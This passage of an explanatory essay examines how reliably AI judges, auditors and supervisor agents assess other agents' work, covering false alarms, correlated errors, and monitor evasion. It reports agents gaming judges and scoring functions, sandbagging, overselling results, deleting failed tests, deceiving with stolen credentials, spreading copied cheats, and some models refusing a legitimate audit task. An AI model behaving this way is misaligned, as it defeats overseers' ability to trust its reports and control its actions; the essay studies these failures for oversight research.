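Measuring results only helps if you measure the right thing. In one cycle of the signup experiment, the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, and signups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would bring in unverified accounts. The simulator counted this as a wrong rejection, but many site owners would have agreed with the judge.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that any test, checklist or judge only approximates what a person wants. People often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. Training a model against an approximation also teaches it to exploit the differences between the approximation and what the person wants.

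The team saw this while training models to build web pages. When the judge read source code and looked at fixed screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that works from recordings of a browser clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the page. Evidence of how a page behaves is harder to inflate than its code, and with this judge the length of the code stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks.

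Judging quality remains difficult even with detailed criteria. In the same study, judges working from code, screenshots and checklists ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual page comparisons. Such a judge can help a team choose a model, but its verdict on a single page is a weak basis for accepting that page.

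Rajasekaran met the same limit in design work. The evaluator scored pages for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, using example scores that reflected Rajasekaran's own preferences. Its scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds of revision, yet Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also shaped the results, and the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs toward a similar look. The evaluator of the music program could discover that the record button did nothing, but it couldn't tell whether a song sounded good, because Claude can't hear.

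## The opposite error: AI auditors that flag sound work

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face without permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the transcripts and pick out a small number of passages for people to read. These agents, which often directed agents of their own, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

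The researchers could check some results against known facts. For example, they used the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI gave them, to test their method of working out when events happened. Accounts of what an agent had done and why were harder to check. The researchers read some passages themselves and sometimes had another agent review a finding, but the passages made little sense without their context. The researchers often had to accept what the analysis agents reported.

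The researchers know of several errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

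METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human team could have read that much material in the time available.

The charitable readings could be due to family preference. In the larger set of 1,196 transcripts, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself and the rest from an unreleased OpenAI model. But the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, so their experience doesn't show whether the cause was family preference or a general tendency to believe what a transcript says. It also doesn't show how often the analysis agents reported problems that weren't there, because measuring that requires transcripts whose correct labels are known.

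### Finding cheats in labeled transcripts

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used such a collection, MALT, which METR (2025) released. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found that 1,014 were sound and 1,676 had some suspect behavior.

The tests cover reward hacking, which means exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the designers didn't intend, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The collection has 103 examples of reward hacking that arose without prompting. METR found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so its researchers instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Sonnet's recorded reasoning. Real sandbagging may be much harder to spot than these staged examples.

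Hall and Thompson ran five models as auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task. Here, the catch rate (also called the true negative rate) is the share of bad runs that an auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking as 98%. In the original tests at the same false-alarm rate, METR's best auditors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. With only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, the difference between 87% and 98% is about eleven runs.

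In one easy case, every auditor flagged a run in which OpenAI's o3 had changed the scoring function so that any program would pass and had described the plan in its reasoning. But in the original tests, o4-mini found nothing suspicious in a run where the agent had slowed down the clock that timed its program.

Hall and Thompson found that auditors raise more false alarms the harder one tries to catch every case. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would make 60% of the flags wrong. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't practical where nearly every case has to be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether auditors favor models from their own developer and have no results yet.

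### How many flags a person would have to check

METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because its staff could check about that many flags during an evaluation. The flags are worth checking only if misconduct is common enough, and we can't estimate how common it is from METR's collection because METR searched for suspicious runs to include.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more realistic figure, based on 8,600 real coding sessions studied for the research group Transluce. Severe cases of overselling success occurred in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in around another 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

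Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 sessions, catches 98% of the misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of the sound sessions:

| Sessions with misconduct | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 499 | 4% |

If 2% of sessions are flawed, a person has to check 686 flagged sessions, about seven in ten of which are sound. At ten minutes per check, that takes 114 hours, 82 of them spent on sound sessions. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 2%, with no loss in the catch rate, for half of the flags to be right.

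The false alarms also affect estimates of how common misconduct is. This auditor flags 6.9% of sessions, more than three times the true share of 2%. The correction used earlier for approval rates recovers the true share, but only if the analyst knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If the rate is really 6% and the analyst assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is 3%. Auditors are therefore less useful for measuring rare misconduct than Hall and Thompson suggest, unless someone has first measured the auditors' false-alarm rate on many similar transcripts.

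The 2% figure in Zhang's study comes from an AI judge, Claude Opus 5. It flagged only about 2% of sessions for each behavior, so its false-alarm rate can't have been much above 2%. The count covers only severe cases, so the bar for inclusion was high. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* explains that the researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge severe findings while they were refining the grading instructions. It made the best case that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether the finding should stand, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. This probably removed some false alarms. But METR found GPT-5.6 Sol too charitable toward agents, so it may have dismissed some real cases too.

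How often an auditor's flags are correct depends on both the auditor and the definition of misconduct. Yang, He and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the coding agents' reports they sampled. If such claims count as misconduct, an auditor that caught 80% of those reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would be right in about 90% of its flags.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

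False alarms also occur in ordinary code review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each program did what the task required, given only the description and the code. Newer models have since replaced these.

Jin and Chen used three prompts. In one they asked only for a yes or no, in another they also asked for a short explanation, and in the longest they asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. The models often rejected correct programs, and the more demanding prompts led to more wrong verdicts. This is surprising because people often ask models for explanations hoping to make them more careful.

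In the two longer prompts, the verdict comes before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led a model to a rejection. The request itself probably made the difference. The longest prompt asks for an explanation and a correction only if the answer is no, so two of its three steps have no purpose unless the model finds a fault. It also tells the model it is a senior engineer specializing in code review, which may suggest that its job is to find faults.

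*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) looked at why judges reject correct code. In 19% of the wrong rejections, the judge had misinterpreted what a statement did. In others it rejected the code because of something it hadn't been shown, such as a function from Java's standard library, or for a reason other than correctness. A few of the rejections turned out to be right, because the tests had missed a fault in the program.

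Incomplete labels can make an auditor look worse in the same way. METR estimates that 6% of the runs it presumed sound but didn't review have the wrong label. A perfect auditor tested on those runs would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, so METR reported results only for runs that people had reviewed.

### What makes a judge strict

The wording of the question is one influence on a judge's verdict. "Find the problem" implies that there is one, so a judge that answers "none" may seem to have failed at its task. It therefore has a reason to present a matter of taste as a fault. Asking "Is this done?" instead invites the judge to look for signs of completion, which an agent's report usually supplies.

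Telling a judge to be skeptical works similarly, but the effect depends on what it is told to doubt. Park and Choi told their judge to reject changes to a web page by default, and it rejected three of the eight changes that helped. Zhang's team instead asked for skepticism about the accusation, which should make an auditor more lenient.

Training can also teach a judge to make unfounded accusations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover unwanted behavior. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward on models whose instructions contained a planted behavior. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to produce alarming findings artificially or to state conclusions it hadn't established. When every model under investigation has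 a planted behavior, an auditor loses no reward by always reporting a problem.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one, and they devoted half of the training to avoiding false alarms. To keep false alarms rare, they had to include models with nothing planted in them. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Training had made it better at finding hidden behavior without increasing how often it raised false alarms.

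### A stricter judge or a better one

A judge can catch more bad work in two ways. It can lower the amount of doubt it needs before rejecting something, which moves its threshold, or it can get better at telling bad work from good, which improves its discrimination. The catch rate alone can't show which has happened. Here is the judge from the refund example, with 80 good cases and 20 bad ones, next to two alternatives:

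| Judge | Good work approved | Bad work rejected | Good cases rejected | Bad cases approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Stricter | 60% | 90% | 32 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better | 90% | 90% | 8 | 2 | 2.6 |

Both alternatives let through only two bad cases. The stricter judge also rejects 24 more good ones, and its d′, the measure of discrimination, stays the same.

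In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, the comment "correct code" lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold for approving programs. The judge approved many more programs, both correct and incorrect, but its ability to tell them apart hardly changed, with d′ going from 1.2 to 1.3.

To find out whether a new instruction has improved a judge, a team has to test the judge on both sound and faulty work. Paired discrimination and AUROC both take the two kinds into account. To get better at telling sound work from faulty work, a judge usually needs more evidence. For code review, Jin and Chen propose running the reviewer's corrected program and the original through the same tests. If the original passes, the objection was probably unfounded.

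Even without better discrimination, a stricter judge may be worth having. Let p be the probability that a piece of work is bad, A the cost of approving bad work and R the cost of rejecting good work. Approving has an expected cost of p·A, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·R. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when:

p > R / (A + R)

If approving bad work is nine times as harmful as rejecting good work, the judge should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being bad, even though much of what it rejects will be sound.

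Whether a stricter judge is worth using also depends on the base rate of bad work. In the table, the stricter judge avoids six wrong approvals but adds 24 wrong rejections, so it is worth using only if a wrong approval does more than four times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If 2% of the cases were bad instead of 20%, a wrong approval would have to do more than 49 times as much harm. A threshold chosen on a test set in which half the cases are faulty, like Jin and Chen's, will therefore be too strict for agents that rarely fail.

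Adjusting the threshold also helps only if scores are spread across the scale. METR found that most of its auditors rarely gave intermediate scores between 0 and 10, so changing the pass mark would have made little difference to their verdicts.

A wrong rejection takes time to check, and it can also lead an agent to damage work that was already correct. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 damaged six of its own programs in this way.

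## Supervisors that decide from subordinates' reports

A supervisor agent often decides from other agents' reports on a piece of work, without examining the work itself. The closest experiment comes from scientific peer review. At a large conference, several reviewers assess each paper, and a senior scientist called an area chair then recommends accepting or rejecting it.

### Nine adjudicators and two sets of reviews

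In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models went through the stages of a real conference (independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion and the final decision), and the researchers compared the results with the judgments that people had recorded at each stage.

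Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

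In a separate test, nine models decided which papers to accept. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had AI reviews and on 5.8% when they had human reviews. With AI reviews, all nine wanted to accept one paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it when they had the human reviews.

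Both percentages are far higher than independent errors would produce. If each adjudicator had decided by coin toss, all nine would have contradicted the conference on only 0.2% of papers (0.5⁹). The adjudicators read the same reviews, so nine matching verdicts were much weaker evidence than nine independent ones would have been.

The gap between 11.2% and 5.8% is harder to interpret. The conferences' area chairs had read the human reviews before deciding, so those reviews were bound to help an adjudicator reach the same decision. Even equally good AI reviews would have led to more contradictions if they emphasized different points. The figures also count only unanimous contradictions. They could rise because AI reviews resemble one another and so make the adjudicators agree more often, even if the average adjudicator did no worse.

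Conference decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging the models. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. The models may therefore have been right in some of the nine-to-nothing contradictions. The correlation between the models' errors also depends on treating the human decisions as correct, because eight models that rightly disagreed with a decision would be counted as sharing an error.

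Tests with answer keys don't have that problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. So the shared errors that Wei and colleagues found are probably real, although their size is uncertain.

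Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

### The same verdict from different reporters

A supervisor also has to interpret a favorable report according to which model wrote it. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four of them rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet gave those ratings to only 7% to 17%. Adjusting for strictness wouldn't make the reviewers interchangeable, because they also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66.

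A harsh reviewer can still miss serious flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles that journals such as *Nature* and *Cell* had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews. But when Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models found it only 17.0% to 60.5% of the time.

Supervisors can also be swayed by which model family a subordinate appears to belong to. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that swapping the model-family labels on subordinates nearly tripled how often a supervisor obtained the response of a subordinate with a risky goal. When another subordinate had contradicted the risky response, supervisors still acted on it in an average of 72% of cases. Of the three defenses they tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

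### What one approval is worth

The approval-rate formula from earlier also shows what a single approval is worth. With g as the share of good work, and TPR and TNR as the supervisor's true positive and true negative rates, the chance that an approved piece of work is good is the rate of good approvals divided by the rate of all approvals:

P(good | approved) = g·TPR / (g·TPR + (1 − g)·(1 − TNR))

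The typical judge of feedback on student programs had a true positive rate of about 96% and a true negative rate of about 25%. If a supervisor with those rates receives 1,000 pieces of work, of which 700 are good, it approves 672 of the good pieces and 225 of the 300 bad ones. Good work makes up 74.9% of the 897 pieces it approves, compared with 70% of all the pieces it received.

| Good work before review | TPR | TNR | Good work among approvals |
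|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 96% | 25% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 96% | 25% | 74.9% |
| 70% | 100% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 70% | 96% | 90% | 95.7% |

If this supervisor caught more bad work, raising its TNR from 25% to 90%, the share of bad work among its approvals would fall from about 25% to 4%. Approving every good piece of work instead would hardly make its approvals more reliable.

The lenient supervisor's rejections are much more informative than its approvals. It rejects 75 bad pieces and 28 good ones, so a rejection raises the chance that a piece is bad from 30% to 73%. A team could reasonably investigate such a supervisor's rejections and give little weight to its approvals.

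A judge's overall approval rate limits how confident a supervisor can be that approved work is good, even if nobody knows the judge's error rates. If a share g of all work is good and the judge approves a share P, then P(good | approved) can't exceed g/P, because the good approvals can't outnumber the good work. For example, if 70% of the work is good and the judge approves 99% of everything, an approval can raise confidence from 70% to at most 70.7%. At least one of the lenient paper reviewers comes close to that limit if "weak accept" counts as approval.

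The calculation also has to use the judge's rates for the kind of work it is judging. GPT-5 rejected 62% of its own failed code tests but about 98% of unrelated models' failures. Suppose its TPR is 96% in both cases and 70% of the work is good. Its approval would then raise confidence that the work is good from 70% to 99% for an unrelated model's work, but only to 85% or 86% for its own. Family preference could similarly make an approval less informative when a supervisor and its subordinates run on related models.

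Small doubts about each part add up in a large project. If an application needs ten pieces, and each has a 94.0% chance of being good after approval, all ten are good only 54% of the time. Without any review, at 92.5% each, the figure would be 46%. (This assumes that faults in one piece don't make faults in another more likely.)

### Adding a second approver

Suppose a second supervisor has the same error rates, and work passes only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both approve about 645 of the 700 good pieces (0.96²) and 169 of the 300 bad ones (0.75²). If their errors are identical, adding the second supervisor doesn't change which work passes.

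| Each supervisor's TNR | One approval | Two, independent errors | Two, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9% good | 79.3% good | 74.9% good |
| 90% | 95.7% good | 99.5% good | 95.7% good |

Even if supervisors' errors are independent, adding a second lenient supervisor helps much less than using one that catches more bad work. Matching one approval from a supervisor with a TNR of 90% would take about nine independent approvals from supervisors with a TNR of 25%. Requiring all nine would also block 31% of the good work, because each supervisor rejects 4% of it.

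Real judges fall between the two extremes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93, so the others caught some that it missed. In each of the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the test can't show how much sound work a supervisor would reject if it acted on every objection.

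The result looks more encouraging than Wei and colleagues' finding that eight models missed at least a third of the human reviewers' points. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a planted error is a definite fault, while a weakness in a conference paper is often a matter of opinion. Both results support collecting reviews separately. A second approver that sees the first one's verdict may follow it, as one of METR's analysis agents seems to have done.

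### Resubmitting the same work in new words

A rejection protects a project only if the subordinate fixes the work or the supervisor keeps rejecting it. Suppose a subordinate keeps resubmitting the same bad work with a new description each time. If the supervisor has a TNR of 25% and its verdicts are independent, the chance of acceptance within n tries is 1 − 0.25ⁿ.

Independence is an extreme assumption, so the table also shows a supervisor that always gives the same verdict on the same piece of work, and one in between. The one in between always rejects 10% of bad work, however the subordinate describes it, and has a five-in-six chance of approving any other bad piece on each try. All three supervisors accept 75% of bad work on the first try.

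| Tries allowed | Independent verdicts | 10% always rejected | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% accepted | 75% accepted | 75% accepted |
| 2 | 94% accepted | 88% accepted | 75% accepted |
| 3 | 98% accepted | 90% accepted | 75% accepted |

With independent verdicts and three tries, the supervisor accepts nearly all work, good or bad. If 70% of the submitted work is good, about 70.3% of the accepted work is good, so the review barely raises the share of good work. Even a supervisor with a TNR of 90% would accept 27% of the bad work within three tries.

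The supervisor can do much better if it remembers earlier verdicts. If verdicts are independent, 74.9% of the work approved on the first try is good, compared with 32% of the work approved only on the second try and 7% of the work approved only on the third, because good work rarely fails twice. Reviewing in a new conversation removes self-attribution bias, but it also hides earlier rejections of the same work. Whoever runs the system can record rejections outside the conversation and refuse another review until the work itself has changed.

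Repeated verdicts are more independent for some judges and tasks than for others. The customer-service judge in Im's study repeated its pass-or-fail verdict on the same episode 98.2% of the time, so resubmitting an identical report would rarely have helped. Scores for papers are less stable. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model tested, gave the same scores in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of papers. Many of the score changes may have been too small to alter a decision.

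New wording can also make approval more likely on average. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviewers scored papers significantly higher after a language model rewrote them, because of changes in style. If rewording a subordinate's report had the same effect, the second try would have a better chance than the first, and the 94% in the table could be too low. The studies don't show how often subordinate agents resubmit unchanged work.

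### From the experiments to real hierarchies

The calculations use error rates from feedback on student programs, and a supervisor of agents may have quite different ones. One comparison suggests that the rates used here aren't unusually pessimistic. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that judged other agents' runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and TNR, was 0.568, or 0.634 after the researchers revised its instructions using its past mistakes. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% has a balanced accuracy of 0.605, which is between the two. But balanced accuracy doesn't show how the errors divide between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, so the chance that work approved by the agent judge is correct could be higher or lower than 74.9%.

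The formula also assumes that the supervisor is equally reliable on every task, which is unlikely. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that when a judge has no reference answer, its ability to solve the problem limits its ability to evaluate answers. The supervisor's approvals would then be least reliable on hard tasks, where subordinates also fail most.

For example, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 90% of the work is good and the supervisor's TNR is 90%. On hard tasks, 50% of the work is good and the TNR is 25%. With a TPR of 96% on both, approved work is good 99% of the time on easy tasks and 56% of the time on hard ones, although the approval is the same in both cases.

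A supervisor can partly overcome this limit by gathering evidence, because checking whether a record button works takes less skill than building a music program.

Judges from different developers share errors in peer review, in feedback on programs and in tests with answer keys, so this is the safest finding to apply to supervisors. The peer-review experiment is weaker evidence of how a supervisor handles reports, because its AI reviewers assessed other people's papers. A subordinate usually reports on its own work and may claim to have finished when it hasn't, which should make its reports less trustworthy than the reviews. But a supervisor can often ask questions or run the work, while an area chair can't repeat a paper's experiments.

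None of these experiments measured error rates in a working hierarchy with several levels of agents. If a middle supervisor passes on only the word "approved", the supervisor above it can't tell whether anyone opened the files. Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiments with hidden evidence suggest that losing this information matters, but they tested single judges rather than chains of judges.

### One accepted cheat and its imitators

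A wrong approval can do harm beyond the one bad piece of work it lets through, because other agents may copy that work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to fit particular tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem, while a cheating agent could make its code return the wrong value the test expected.

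In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. Software marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

To isolate the effect of approval, Vaid then changed only the cheat's label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted". Adding one line to note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so correcting a wrong approval afterwards only partly undid its effect.

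In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved 1 of 172 cheats, a true negative rate of over 99%. Yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone in an earlier experiment. They could still see from the record how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

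Agents also seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Many that copied an accepted cheat mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. Among agents working alone with nothing to copy, a single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat.

Honest agents' warnings worked best before the approval. When one agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of its teammates still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. After one teammate's unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two.

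The cheating also spread without any approvals. Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

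These rates come from a situation designed to tempt agents, in which no honest solution could pass, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would copy a cheat if honest work could also succeed. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Opus 5.5 may behave differently in other settings.

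### Bad procedures that never fail

Wrong approvals can also stop a system from discarding what doesn't work. Some agents improve themselves by storing "skills" (instructions or code for a kind of task) and deleting those that fail too often. When the tasks have no answer key, a language model judge decides what counts as a failure. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Curator*, argue that a biased judge can silently disable this deletion. The stored skills may then make the agent perform worse than it would with none.

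Suppose the agent relies on the judge from the earlier calculations and tries to delete any skill that succeeds less than half the time. A skill that really succeeds 40% of the time gets an approval rate of 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 83%, so the agent keeps it. The agent even keeps a skill that never works, because the judge approves 75% of failures. Running more trials doesn't help, because the average settles on the inflated rate.

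Comparing skills with each other would be safer than using a fixed pass mark. A perfect skill would get 96% from this judge and a useless one 75%, so the better skill would still score higher after enough trials. That assumes the judge is equally lenient toward every skill. If it isn't, a skill that teaches an agent to write convincing reports could score higher than one that teaches it to do the work.

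Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes related failures in commercial systems that rewrote their own prompts to get higher scores from a judge. Over several months of contract analysis, legal review and code assessment, Wahi recorded eleven ways the scores went wrong. In one, agents found stored answer keys and reached a 100% pass rate when their true capability was 68%. Rewriting the judge's grading instructions eventually stopped helping. Wahi recommends treating the judge's verdict as advice and letting fixed checks, which the judge can't override, decide whether to keep a change. The paper is an operator's account of its own systems and has no controlled comparison.

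### Approval that nobody can vouch for

When a supervisor approves work from a report, a system can record a decision that no one has checked. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this follows from the purpose of orchestration software, which is to coordinate agents. It assigns tasks, tracks which are open and records when an agent declares that it has finished. These functions confirm that the agents have followed a protocol to its end, but not that their work is right. Problems arise when someone downstream treats completion of the protocol as evidence of quality.

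Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a faulty change that a person has approved. The person cites the automated checks, which passed. Those checks relied partly on an agent's statement that it had run the tests, and the orchestration software had confirmed only that the agent reported being finished. Every component worked as designed, but nobody with the authority to approve the change also understood it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a "responsibility vacuum".

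Romanchuk and Bondar expect it to appear whenever agents produce changes faster than people can check them. If a reviewer can properly check 20 changes in an eight-hour day, each gets 24 minutes. If agents produce 200 and each needs the reviewer's approval, each gets 2.4 minutes, and the reviewer has little choice but to rely on summaries and passing checks. They also argue that adding automated checks makes this worse, because reviewers look at the new results instead of the code.

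They offer no data for this, and better checks may well reduce the number of faults even if people read less code. Anthropic's Claude Code team, for instance, more than doubled the number of changes it merged while undoing a smaller share of them. The argument concerns whether anyone understands and can answer for a particular change, so this example doesn't refute it. But the example does mean that a responsibility vacuum and poor quality are separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the other.

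Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. An organization can slow its agents until people can keep up with checking their work, accept responsibility for automated decisions as an organization, or make someone responsible for whole batches of changes instead of each one. A person responsible for a batch can pick 100 approved changes at random over a few weeks and check each one thoroughly, instead of skimming all 200 changes. If 94 are good, then probably between 87% and 98% of all the approved changes are good. This estimate doesn't require knowing the supervisor agent's error rates.
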